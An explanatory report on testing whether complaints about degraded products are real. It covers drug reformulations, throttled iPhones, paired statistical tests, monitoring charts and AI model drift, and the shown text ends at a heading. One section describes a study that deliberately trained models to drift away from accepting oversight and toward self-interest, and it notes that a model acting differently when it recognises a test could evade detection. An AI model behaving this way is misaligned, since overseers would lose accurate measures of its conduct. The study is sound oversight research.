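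The manufacturer and an independent laboratory retested every batch supplied in New Zealand and found no fault that could explain the reports. The other main evidence was a bioequivalence study, which tests whether two versions of a drug deliver the same amount to the blood at the same speed. Thirty-six healthy volunteers took a single dose of each version, more than a month apart, in 2002 and 2003. The new version passes if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of new to old lies between 80% and 125%. After the researchers allowed for the body's own hormone, the interval for total exposure was 82% to 98%, which is within the limits, but the interval for the peak level was 77% to 89%, which extends below them. Medsafe accepted this because the hormone stays in the body so long that the peak hardly matters.

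Given these tests, a serious fault, such as missing hormone, is very unlikely. But the interval for total exposure lies entirely below 100%, so the volunteers probably absorbed slightly less from the new tablet. Medsafe also says a small number of levothyroxine patients will notice a change of formulation. The study compared the new tablet with a version sold in Europe, which was apparently not the tablet New Zealanders had just stopped taking.

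The reports are mixed evidence. About 53% described symptoms of too little thyroid hormone, and some patients recovered after slightly raising their dose, as one would expect if they were absorbing less of the hormone. In 92 reports the patient improved after stopping the new tablet, and in 30 the symptoms returned when the patient restarted it. The monitoring centre concluded that "a real issue is apparent". However, patients knew which tablet they were taking, so expectation could have produced the same pattern. A slightly lower dose also does not readily explain the many reports of eye pain and headache.

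Publicity cannot explain how the surge began, because the centre received 41 reports in the eight months before the coverage, compared with 14 in the previous three decades. The patients in those 41 reports may still have expected trouble, because the tablets looked different and the manufacturer had told doctors and pharmacists about the change.

Evidence from other countries is inconsistent. In a statement that Scoop published in September 2008, Medsafe said that countries with comparable reporting systems had not seen a rise. But according to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, a similar change in Denmark in 2006 also led to hundreds of reports. When the new version reached Israel in 2011, health professionals began hearing about hormonal problems before they knew that the tablet had changed. They could not have suggested the new formulation to patients as a cause, so the Israeli reports are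 some of the best evidence of a real effect.

Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018), in *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, argue that the coverage corrected chronic under-reporting and did not merely create a scare. Fourteen reports in three decades was surely too few, so the 2,000-fold increase partly reflects how rarely anyone had reported before. Most likely, the change affected a minority of patients, and many others blamed it for unrelated symptoms. To estimate the size of each group, researchers would have had to give the patients who complained both versions without telling them which was which.

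### Seventeen reports about the same hormone

A much smaller number of complaints about levothyroxine led to stronger action in Britain. *Suspension of the Teva marketing authorisation for Levothyroxine 100 microgram tablets* (2013), a report by the British medicines regulator, MHRA, describes 17 complaints about all brands of the drug between January 2010 and early February 2012. Thirteen concerned Teva's tablet, which had only 30% to 37% of the market. If the complaints were independent and the brands equally good, at least 13 of the 17 would concern Teva's tablet about once in a thousand times.

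The reports were not fully independent, because some came in clusters from the same doctors' practices. But most of the recent ones included blood tests, which showed that patients had lost control of their thyroid condition after changing to Teva's tablet. The tablet had passed its required tests, but the regulator's laboratory then used a test that better distinguished between formulations, and found that Teva's tablet released much less of its hormone than the other brands did. The regulator suspended the product in February 2012. It had not established how much the difference mattered to patients, but by then it also knew that Teva's manufacturing process did not match the approved one.

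### Budeprion: when the complaints were right

In December 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Budeprion XL 300 mg, a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL that Impax made and Teva sold. In the first half of 2007 the agency received 85 reports from patients who had switched to it, according to FDA's *Review of Therapeutic Equivalence*. In 78 of them, treatment became less effective after the switch. More than half of the patients who switched back said they improved.

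Depression often returns without any change of drug, so some patients would have relapsed soon after switching even if the two tablets had been identical. ICIS's *Budeprion XL 300 and Wellbutrin XL 300* (2008) reports that Teva called the rate of complaints normal for a prescription drug. Teva also rejected a private laboratory's test of how fast the tablets dissolved, run by ConsumerLab.com, because the FDA judged equivalence by levels of the drug in the blood. Citeline's *Teva’s generic Wellbutrin XL equivalence validated* reports that the FDA reaffirmed the products' equivalence on 16 April 2008.

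But nobody had compared blood levels for the 300 mg tablet, the one patients were complaining about. FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013) explains that the manufacturer had tested the 150 mg tablet, and the agency had assumed the result also held for the 300 mg one. The FDA asked the companies to test the larger tablet on patients who had complained, but the companies ended that study in late 2011 because they could not recruit enough people.

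The FDA had meanwhile decided to sponsor its own study, in which 24 healthy volunteers took both products. The results, which arrived in August 2012, showed that Budeprion did not release the drug into the blood at the same rate or to the same extent as Wellbutrin. According to The Medical Letter (2012), Budeprion released it faster. In October, nearly six years after approving Budeprion, the FDA announced that the products were not equivalent. The study refutes the main reason for dismissing the complaints, though it does not prove that the tablet caused every relapse.

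Budeprion had also attracted plenty of publicity. The consumer health columnists at The People's Pharmacy had received hundreds of messages about it. An overseer who dismissed every complaint that followed a newspaper column would have been wrong about this drug.

The FDA also asked the makers of four other generic versions to test their 300 mg tablets. Three versions passed, but the one made by Watson failed, even though the agency had linked the early complaints to Teva's product. A lack of complaints about a product therefore does not show that it is sound.

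### The slow iPhones

Many people have long believed that Apple slows down old iPhones to sell new ones. Laura Trucco, a doctoral student at Harvard, found that Google searches for "iPhone slow" rose sharply around each new release, as BGR reported. In *Hold the Phone* (2014), the economist Mullainathan pointed out that the searches showed only that people suddenly felt their phones were slow. They might have felt this because a newer model had just appeared, or because new software really did slow down older phones.

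In *Is it true that iPhones get slower over time?* (October 2017), Futuremark, which makes a performance test for phones, tried to answer the question by analysing more than 100,000 test results from seven iPhone models. It plotted the average score for each month and found that graphics performance had stayed level. Processor scores showed "a very slight drop", which the company thought few users would notice. It concluded that there was no sign of a conspiracy.

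Two months later an iPhone owner wrote on Reddit that a new battery had made a slow phone fast again. Geekbench (2017), the publisher of another performance test, then plotted the spread of individual scores instead of their average. On the iPhone 6s, scores under version 10.2.0 of Apple's software formed one peak. Under version 10.2.1 a large peak remained near the average, but several smaller ones appeared at lower scores. Batteries wear out gradually, so such an abrupt change suggested that the software was the cause.

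Apple confirmed this on 20 December 2017. It said that old batteries could not always supply enough current, and that it had limited performance on some models to stop them shutting down (Gray, 2017, *Yes, Apple Is Slowing Down Your Old iPhone*). It apologised on 28 December (Fortune, 2017).

An average can hide a large loss that affects few people. Suppose 1,000 phones each score 100, and an update halves the scores of the 80 with worn batteries. The average falls only from 100 to 96, but a plot of individual scores would show a new peak at 50.

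Futuremark also looked in places where the effect was absent or weak. It began with the iPhone 5s, because deliberate slowing should be most obvious on the oldest phones, but Apple's feature applied to later models. It started with graphics scores, but the feature limited the processor. iPhone 7 scores changed only with iOS 11.2.0, which came out after Futuremark's analysis.

Geekbench's founder told Canada's parliament about a similar failure. Poole (2018), in *iPhone Performances and their Batteries*, said that users had complained of slow iPhones in September 2017, but his company could not reproduce the problem. A tester whose phone had a healthy battery would have seen nothing wrong.

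Apple's admission supports only part of the belief. The searches Mullainathan discussed date from years before the battery feature, so the feature cannot have caused them. Apple also said the feature was meant to prevent shutdowns, not to sell new phones. Some owners were right that their phones had slowed down but wrong about the reason, and a history of unproven accusations probably made them easier to dismiss.

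### Comparing complaints across products

A raw count of complaints is hard to interpret because it depends on how many people use a product and how readily they complain. Disproportionality analysis avoids part of this problem by testing whether a particular fault makes up an unusually large share of a product's complaints. Suppose a regulator has these reports about one tablet and a group of comparable tablets.

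| | Reports naming the fault | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tablet | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Comparable tablets | 200 | 7,800 | 8,000 |

The fault appears in 15% of the reports on the tablet and 2.5% of those on comparable tablets. Analysts often compare the odds, which are the number of reports that name the fault divided by the number that do not. The odds are 60 ÷ 340 = 0.176 for the tablet and 200 ÷ 7,800 = 0.0256 for the others. The reporting odds ratio is 0.176 ÷ 0.0256 = 6.9, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.1 to 9.4.

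A general increase in complaining does not change the ratio. If the tablet's users become twice as likely to report every kind of problem, the figures become 120 and 680, and the ratio is still 6.9. But the calculation includes only people who reported something, so a ratio of 6.9 does not mean that the tablet makes the fault 6.9 times as likely.

Publicity about the particular fault does affect the ratio. Suppose that before a television programme the regulator had 350 reports on the tablet, and only 10 of them named the fault. The ratio was then (10 ÷ 340) ÷ 0.0256 = 1.1, which means almost no difference from other tablets. The programme prompts 50 more people to report the fault, which produces the figures in the table. The ratio rises from 1.1 to 6.9, although the tablet has not changed.

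Something similar happened with venlafaxine. By MacKrill and colleagues' averages, mentions of suicidal thoughts rose from about 7 per 100 reports before the coverage to about 30 per 100 during the television items.

Publicity about a different fault can hide a real one. If a programme about headaches brings in 600 reports, all of headaches, the 60 reports of the original fault become 60 out of 1,000, and the ratio falls from 6.9 to 2.5.

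The regulator can calculate the ratio separately for reports that arrived before the publicity. This removes the distortion but discards most of the data. In the example, the confidence interval for the early ratio of 1.1 runs from about 0.6 to 2.2, so the tablet might still have twice the usual odds. The ratio also depends on the comparison group. If doctors give the tablet mainly to people with migraine, headaches will make up a large share of its reports even if it never causes one.

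### What makes a surge informative

Some features of a surge in complaints should make an overseer take it more seriously, although each can mislead. How much evidence the overseer needs before acting depends instead on how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm or ignoring a real decline.

Complaints carry more weight if they began before the publicity. The overseer should use the date each complaint arrived, because someone who has just watched a programme may decide that the trouble started months ago. But patients can hear of a suspected problem in a waiting room or on a forum before any journalist does. Some honest complaints also come late. A patient who absorbs too little thyroid hormone may take weeks to feel ill, and may not suspect the tablet until a newspaper mentions it.

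A surge of complaints soon after a product changes is better evidence of a real decline if such changes are rare. If a restaurant alters its menu every Monday, every surge will follow a change by less than a week. The evidence is also weaker if customers knew about the change, because the announcement could have prompted the complaints. It is strongest when people complain before they learn of the change, as happened with Eltroxin in Israel. A poor match in timing does not rule out a real problem. The British regulator suspected an ingredient that Teva had last changed in 2008, but complaints peaked in 2009 and again in 2011. With software, some users may receive a change weeks after others, which was one difficulty in interpreting the complaints about Claude Code.

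Specific complaints also carry more weight, especially if other people can test them. The Reddit post about iPhones was valuable because anyone with an old phone could replace the battery and measure the speed again. The repair site iFixit tried this on four phones, some of which scored as low as 40% of the normal figure, and was surprised by the results. But people can copy specific details. After television news mentioned "brain zaps", reports of electric-shock sensations rose from none to an average of 7 a month. A fault that the overseer cannot reproduce may also be real, because it may depend on a condition that the test left out.

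Complaints are stronger evidence when the people making them did not influence each other. General practitioners sent in 35% of the Eltroxin reports, but a doctor's report that only records what a patient believes adds no independent evidence. A blood test adds more, because its result does not depend on what the patient thinks of the tablet. But doctors may test mainly the patients who complain, and some of those would have had abnormal results on the old tablet too. The overseer also has to remove duplicates. In Britain, for example, some people complained about the same levothyroxine tablet to both the regulator and Teva.

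Finally, the overseer can ask whether the problem appears among the people a suspected cause would affect. Slow iPhones tended to have old batteries, and the slowdown reached each model with a particular software version. Poole found a similar spread of scores for the iPhone 6s in Canada and the United States, as expected if the same software was responsible. By contrast, New Zealand's Southland region produced more than its share of the early Eltroxin reports. The monitoring centre thought a local newspaper's coverage was the likely reason.

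But local coverage can also reveal real cases that other regions fail to report. If the overseer divides complaints by age, region, model and date, some group will probably stand out by chance, and it is easy to think of a cause that fits. A restaurant owner who suspects the new stock should therefore write down which dishes contain it before sorting the complaints. If customers complain just as often about dishes made without it, the stock is probably not the main cause.

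## Testing the thing itself against a frozen reference

Complaints can suggest where to look, but a restaurant owner has to test the soup to find out whether it has got worse. She has to turn the complaint into something measurable, choose cases that match what the complainants do, find a frozen reference, compare old and new blind, analyse the results in pairs and work out how small a decline the test could have detected. A mistake at any step can produce a false alarm or hide a real decline.

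### Choosing what to measure

"The soup is worse" is too vague to test. If the customer means it is watery, the owner can boil equal portions dry and weigh what remains. If he means it is bland, she needs tasters. A test that doesn't measure the quality he complained about can't show whether he is right.

Two studies of compressed AI models show how much this choice matters. Developers can run a model more cheaply by storing its weights less precisely, for example with 4 bits per number instead of 16. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) compared a 4-bit model with its 16-bit original and found no difference in the quality of its prose, down to a limit of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tested 4-bit versions of three models on hard questions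 in subjects such as science and mathematics, and all three scored significantly lower than the originals. Both results can be true because the studies measured different qualities, so a test of prose would be little help in checking a complaint that a model had got worse at mathematics.

The test cases also have to match how the complainants use the product. If the complaints come from people who order takeaway, the owner should test soup that has spent half an hour in a takeaway carton.

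The complainants' examples are a good guide to what to test, but they can be misleading. Suppose two versions of an AI assistant each have an 80% chance of answering any given question correctly. Users send in 100 questions that the current version got wrong. If the overseer puts those questions to the old version, it will answer about 80 correctly and look far better. She should instead put every question to both versions, without counting the original answers, and add other questions of the same kind.

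### Keeping the reference frozen

A restaurant can keep its old recipe and a software company its old program, but customers who use an AI model over the internet depend on the company that serves it to keep the old version. A dated model name does not guarantee that the model stays the same.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 language model services from 10 companies every hour for more than four months. They sent a very short prompt and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its answer. These probabilities vary a little even between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over many requests. They found nine likely changes among 14 services run by Fireworks and 11 among 71 run by Chutes.

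Most services do not reveal those probabilities. A later paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), instead uses prompts on which two possible first words are almost tied, so that even a slight change to the model will alter which is more likely. Daily checks of 53 services over 23 days found eight lasting changes. A company's public log directly confirmed one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. Both methods can detect that a model has changed, but not whether it has become better or worse.

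Even an unchanged reference can give different results under different settings. In one of Kübler and colleagues' tests, a compressed model scored 18%, against the original's 57%. When they spot-checked the same compressed model with different serving software, its score dropped much less, so they suspect a bug in the first program. An overseer who had run the old and new versions on different software could easily have mistaken a software problem for a decline in the model.

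*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. The overseer should therefore also run both versions on the same equipment with the same settings, preferably alternating between the two.

But that precaution hides any fault in the shared equipment, just as bad tap water could spoil both the old soup and the new. If the comparison shows no difference, the overseer should also test the product as customers receive it and compare the results with answers saved before the complaints began.

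### Old and new mathematics scripts, side by side

People have long complained that the standard of mathematics has fallen in A-levels, the exams that many school leavers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take before university. The students of 1964 can't be retested as teenagers, but some of their exam scripts survive. For *Fifty years of A-level mathematics*, Jones, Wheadon and colleagues obtained 66 scripts from the exam regulator's archive. The scripts dated from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012 and had been graded A, B or E, the lowest pass. There were six for each grade in each year, except that the archive had no B scripts for 1996.

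Old print and handwriting would have revealed a script's age, so the team typed all the questions in one style, and a single researcher copied out all the answers, leaving out the marks and the examiners' comments. They then cut the scripts into 546 answers to individual questions.

Twenty doctoral students in mathematics each looked at 250 pairs of answers and decided which of the two came from the better mathematician. The team avoided professional examiners, who might have recognised the papers. In a survey afterwards, none of the judges guessed that the study was about standards over time.

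A statistical model turned the judges' 5,000 choices into a score for each answer. The model assumes that the higher-scoring answer in a comparison is more likely to win, and that its chances rise with the gap between the two scores. It then finds the scores that best fit the choices. An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time.

The scores fell between 1968 and 1996, but the archive had nothing from the years in between, so the study cannot show when in that period the decline happened. By 2012, students with a B were performing at about the level of students with an E in the 1960s.

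Jones and colleagues found no decline between 1996 and 2012. The later scripts scored 0.29 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 points lower to 1.12 points higher. One grade was worth about 0.39 points in this study, so the result is compatible with a fall of up to 1.4 grades or a rise of up to nearly three. The comparison used only 24 scripts and could easily have missed a decline of a whole grade.

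Judges might have favored students who answered an easy question in full over those who struggled with a hard one, so the team wrote perfect answers to the questions from every year and asked 18 of the judges to compare them. The judges again preferred the answers to the 1960s papers, so a preference for easy questions did not produce the decline. The result also suggests that the judges gave credit for harder questions. Some of the decline may therefore come from the questions in the later papers, because students cannot show a skill that is not tested.

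The judges also applied the values of present-day mathematicians, who may care about different skills than their predecessors did. AQA, the examination board that set the 2012 paper, funded the study (Loughborough University, 2016). Blind judging made it harder for AQA's interest to affect the result.

Earlier studies show what can go wrong without such precautions. Jones and colleagues describe one from 1998 in which the judges correctly guessed the study's purpose. In another, examiners marked 1963 scripts by 1973 criteria, so students got no credit for work that the later syllabus did not cover.

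A third study used a test that a university gave unchanged to new students in 1991 and 2001. The results suggested that a failing grade in 1991 was equivalent to a B in 2001, but the two groups were selected differently. In 1991 the university tested only students whose mathematics it was worried about, while in 2001 it tested everyone whose course involved a lot of mathematics.

Retyping is slow but seems necessary. Jones, Foster and Hunter (2022), in *Comparing examination standards without graded candidate scripts*, looked for a less laborious method and concluded that the papers still had to be in a consistent format. Someone comparing answers from two AI models should likewise remove the models' names and any layout that identifies them, unless the complaint is about the layout.

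As another safeguard, a restaurant can give some tasters two bowls of the same soup. If they report a difference between those bowls as often as between the old soup and the new, the procedure is producing the reported differences.

### Counting the answers that changed

When someone can mark each result right or wrong, the overseer can give both versions the same tasks and compare their results task by task. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon recommend doing this for AI models with a form of the statistical test McNemar published in 1947.

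Suppose the old version of a model passes 1,400 of 2,000 tasks, or 70%, and the new version passes 1,380, or 69%.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 1,340 | 60 |
| Old version fails | 40 | 560 |

The two versions got the same result on 1,900 tasks, so those tasks give no information about which version is better. The other 100 tasks flipped, 60 from pass to fail and 40 from fail to pass. If the versions were equally good, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test's p-value is the chance of getting 60 or more heads in 100 tosses, which is about 0.03.

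An overseer who looks only at the two totals will reach a different conclusion. If she treats 70% and 69% as independent results, the standard error of the difference is √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 2,000 + 0.69 × 0.31 ÷ 2,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. The fall of 1 point is smaller than one standard error, and the p-value is about 0.25.

That calculation allows for the chance that one version got easier tasks. Both versions had the same tasks, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The standard error for the paired comparison is the square root of the share of flips divided by the number of tasks, √(0.05 ÷ 2,000), or 0.5 points.

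If the tasks change between the two runs, the luck no longer cancels out and the paired test does not apply. The new tasks may also be harder, which would make an unchanged model look worse. A change in how the answers are marked can have the same effect. Kübler and colleagues had to drop a mathematics test for their largest model because the marking software failed to read its answers properly, and even the original model scored close to zero.

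The test is one-sided, so it detects only a decline. That is fair if the overseer was investigating a decline before she saw the results. If she would have been just as interested in an improvement, the p-value doubles to about 0.06.

### What the paired test found

Kübler and colleagues tried the method on several open models, using up to 25,282 tasks for each comparison. They first made four changes that should not have affected quality, such as running the same command again or using a different type of chip. Each change flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of the tasks, because tiny rounding errors can change an answer. About as many flips went one way as the other, so the test correctly detected no decline.

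The number of flips alone is a poor sign of degradation. Two ways of running one model at lower precision each flipped about 9% of the tasks. One lowered the score by 0.8 points, which the test clearly flagged, and the other left the score practically unchanged.

The smallest fall they detected in the pooled results was 0.3 points, on about 20,000 tasks. The evidence for this fall is weaker than it sounds, because they ran three versions of the test and reported a decline if any of them gave a p-value below 0.05, which could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. The lowest of the three p-values was 0.025, and they tested more than a dozen model versions.

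To save time, they suggest leaving out tasks that are unlikely to flip. They ran one model ten times with some randomness added, and 5,604 of 12,032 tasks gave the same result every time. The remaining tasks included more than 85% of those that flipped when they later tested two compressed versions. But an overseer investigating complaints should keep some of the easy tasks, to detect whether an update has made the model fail at something it always used to do well.

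### The smallest decline a test would find

A result of "no significant decline" means little unless the overseer also gives the detection limit, which is the smallest decline that the test would probably have found. Kübler and colleagues give a formula for the chance of detecting a true fall of a given size. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, it is

chance of detection = Φ(fall × √(number of tasks ÷ share that flip) − 1.645),

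where Φ converts a position on a standard bell curve into a probability. With 2,000 tasks, 5% of them flipping and a true fall of 1 point, the calculation is 0.01 × √(2,000 ÷ 0.05) = 2, then 2 − 1.645 = 0.355, which corresponds to a probability of 64%. The table gives the chance of detecting the same 1-point fall in other tests.

| Number of tasks | 5% of tasks flip | 10% of tasks flip |
|---|---|---|
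| 500 | 26% | 17% |
| 2,000 | 64% | 41% |
| 4,300 | 90% | 67% |

So with 2,000 tasks, the overseer will miss a 1-point fall more than a third of the time, even under the better conditions. She needs about 4,300 tasks for a 90% chance of finding it. With only 2,000, she has a 90% chance of finding a fall of about 1.5 points. If she finds none, she should report that she found no decline and would probably have found one of 1.5 points or more.

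She should decide beforehand how large a decline would matter, because that determines how many tasks she needs. An average can also hide a serious failure in a small group, as it did with the slow iPhones. Suppose 1% of the 2,000 tasks involve reading tables, and the old version passed 70% of those but the new version fails them all. The overall score falls by 0.7 points, which is below the detection limit. Users who work with tables will complain, but the overseer won't find the problem unless she tests tables separately.

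### An instrument that measures its own noise

Some complaints are about how an AI model tends to behave rather than whether its answers are correct. Kaplan calls a model's stable tendencies its disposition. These tendencies include whether it refuses dangerous requests, accepts being stopped, and declines power or resources its task does not need. Further training for an unrelated purpose can change them by accident.

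To test a way of detecting such changes, Kaplan deliberately caused some. Kaplan further trained two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan then asked the models about other subjects, and a separate AI model classified their replies. The reference was the same model trained only on correct medical advice, so any difference came from the harmful content rather than the extra training.

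Kaplan estimated the noise by having every version answer every question twice. Nothing changes between the two rounds, so any difference between them is due to chance. On the questions about self-interest, the two rounds differed significantly for 2 of 40 versions, as expected from a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

Scoring the same replies twice showed that the classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise. The models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest, so adding questions would improve precision more than a better classifier would. These would have to be new questions, not rewordings of old ones. Each of the 30 questions on self-interest came in six wordings, but a model tends to answer all six alike, so Kaplan counted them as 30 independent pieces of evidence, not 180.

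The detection limit was about 3 percentage points when a model initially gave the desired answer nearly every time, and 6 to 11 points when its answers varied more. Halving the limit would take four times as many questions.

In a preliminary run, Kaplan combined seven kinds of behaviour into one score. After fully harmful training, the score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But the share of good answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points, and the share on accepting human oversight fell by about 16, although the second result was borderline. The other five kinds of behaviour diluted these drops in the combined score.

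Picking out the largest changes after seeing the results tends to exaggerate them, so Kaplan wrote new questions for these two kinds of behaviour and tested again. This time, self-interest fell by 12 points, with a confidence interval of 8 to 17.

The most important result came from Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. The table shows how much its share of good answers on self-interest changed, in percentage points, with reasoning on and off.

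| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers seemed unaffected, and Kaplan could rule out a change of more than about 3 points in either direction. With reasoning off, the same version's share of good answers was 30 points lower. Letting it write just 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the change.

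The result with reasoning on was accurate for that setting, but it would have misled anyone who used the model with reasoning off, as many companies do to save time and money. An overseer therefore has to find out which settings the complainants use, because she may dismiss a correct report if she tests only the standard ones.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Kaplan tested two small models, only one of which could reason, and caused the changes deliberately. The questions also looked like test questions, so a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test might have escaped detection.

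### Watching for a change every day

Instead of testing only after a complaint, the overseer can test continuously, so that she already has a record when the next complaint arrives. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends monitoring AI models in use the way factories monitor a production line, by choosing a score, learning how it normally varies, and sounding an alarm when it departs from that pattern.

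The simplest tool is a control chart. The overseer calculates the average and standard deviation of the score over a reference period when the system was working well, then sets limits a chosen number of standard deviations either side of the average. Any result outside those limits triggers an alarm (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026, *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*).

Suppose an overseer gives a model 500 randomly chosen tasks a day, and it normally fails 30% of them, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If she sets an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, it will sound when the daily failure rate exceeds 36%. That will happen by chance about once every two years. But if the true failure rate rises to 33%, most days will still be under the limit, and the alarm will take about 15 days on average to sound.

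A cumulative sum finds small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the evidence from many days. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) gives the rule. Each day, the overseer subtracts the usual failure rate and a small allowance from that day's failure rate, then adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, she resets it to zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold.

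With an allowance of 1 point and a threshold of 10, daily failure rates of 33%, 34%, 31%, 35% and 33% bring the total to 2, 5, 5, 9 and 11. The alarm sounds on the fifth day, although no single day exceeded 36%. On average, this rule would detect a rise to 33% in about six days and give a false alarm about once every two and a half years. These averages assume that the daily results vary independently and follow a bell curve.

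The reference period can be fixed or move with the calendar. Helm and colleagues show the drawback of each in a simulated group of AI agents that learned from one another. Fixed limits repeatedly triggered false alarms during ordinary learning. Limits based on the most recent 200 steps avoided this problem and still caught an agent that turned harmful within 10 steps. But when the agent took 800 steps to turn harmful, the limits moved with it and mostly missed the change. Similarly, if a kitchen waters down its stock a little every month, an owner who always compares this month with the last three may never see a decline, so she should keep at least one comparison with a fixed date.

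The limits also have to reflect all the normal variation. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes a monitor that gave false alarms on all three healthy training runs in the test, although its limits were at least 12 standard deviations wide. The standard deviation measured only the variation within a run, but healthy runs differed from each other more than that. A restaurant that bases its limits on one cook's soup will have the same problem when an equally good cook takes over.

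### Why repeated looks create false alarms

A test's 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the overseer looks once, at a time she chose in advance. If she tests each day's results separately for 20 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If she instead tests the running total each day, the chance falls to about 25%, because the tests share most of their data. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) warns against checking repeatedly and stopping as soon as the result looks significant.

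Control charts allow for repeated checking by setting limits wide enough for years of daily checks. Another option is an e-process, a measure of evidence that remains valid no matter how often the analyst checks it. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) explains that the analyst can stop at any time, even as soon as the evidence seems decisive, without raising the false-alarm rate.

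One way to build an e-process is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on every flipped task. She stakes 20% of her money that the flip went from pass to fail, so her money grows by 20% when she is right and shrinks by 20% when she is wrong. If the two versions are equally good, the bets are fair, and the chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The overseer can therefore watch her money all day and report a decline if it reaches $20.

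In the example with 60 flips one way and 40 the other, the gambler ends with 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about $7.50. The same results gave a p-value of 0.03 in a single planned test, but an overseer who has been looking all along needs more data than that. If the pattern continues to 120 flips one way and 80 the other, the gambler will have about $56, well past the threshold.

### When the use has moved

A monitor that scores real customers' questions can also raise an alarm when the product has not changed but customers are asking for different things. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) describes a prototype that looks for such shifts by tracking how often reusing a stored answer would be correct in borderline cases. On customer-service questions to two companies, it flagged the one where that rate had shifted and raised no false alarm for the one where it was stable, but two companies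 are too few to show how reliable it is.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied how much such shifts matter, using a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. In a sample they read, later prompts tended to be longer and to give more detailed formatting instructions.

They then trained pairs of smaller models that differed only in their training prompts. One model's prompts ended at a certain month, while the other's also included prompts from a later month. Both models then answered new prompts from that later month. An AI judge preferred the up-to-date model 44% of the time and the out-of-date one 37% of the time, and the rest were ties. Being out of date was therefore a small disadvantage on average, and it tended to grow as the gap between the two months lengthened.

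The study's headline "73% average loss" is the share of comparisons that the mismatched models lost, averaged over shifts in time, user group and place. It is not a 73% drop in quality. The models lost about 88% of comparisons when their training prompts came from a different group of users or a different place.

By the study's main measure, prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between months, yet the models lost twice as often in the user-group comparison. Something besides the difference in prompts may have contributed. The study also compared pairs of models at one point in time, so it does not show how much worse a single unchanged model would seem to its users a year later.

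An overseer can separate a change in use from a change in the product by saving a sample of tasks each year and running the old and new versions on both the old and new tasks. Suppose each version of an AI assistant correctly completes the following shares of tasks.

| | Last year's tasks | This year's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's version | 80% | 72% |
| This year's version | 79% | 66% |

Users got good results 80% of the time last year and get them 66% of the time now. The top row shows that 8 points of that fall come from harder tasks, because the old version also does worse on them. The right-hand column shows that the other 6 points come from the new version.

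If the overseer had used only last year's tasks, she would have found a fall of 1 point and might have dismissed the complaints. If she had only compared last year's score on the old tasks with this year's score on the new ones, she would have blamed the new version for the whole 14-point fall. She needs the old tasks to compare results across the years, and the new ones to find faults that affect what people do now.

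## Complaints that AI models got worse: what investigations found

People who use an AI model over the internet can rarely compare it with last month's version, because only the developer has both. Resolving complaints that a model has gotten worse usually depends on what the developer finds and decides to publish. Since 2023, developers have confirmed some of these complaints and found only small faults behind others, and several remain unresolved.

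### A change in behaviour or a loss of ability

In mid-2023 many users said that OpenAI's model GPT-4 had got worse. The researchers Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions. Facchini recounts in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) that they found large differences in how the two versions handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and that OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the model.

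The first version of "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98% to 2% between March and June 2023. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was doing much to check the numbers. If all the numbers had been non-prime, the test would have shown a huge improvement. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing also fell, from 52% to 10%, but largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code.

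Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability (what it can do with suitable prompting) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). A change in behaviour does not prove a loss of capability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added non-prime numbers to the test and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked to. The answers to those prompts did get worse, even if a different prompt might have restored their accuracy.

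As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, people whose software depends on a model's old answers suffer whether the model has lost a capability or only changed its behaviour. The distinction matters more for fixing the problem, because changing the settings or instructions can restore old behaviour but not a lost capability.

### What can change behind a model's name

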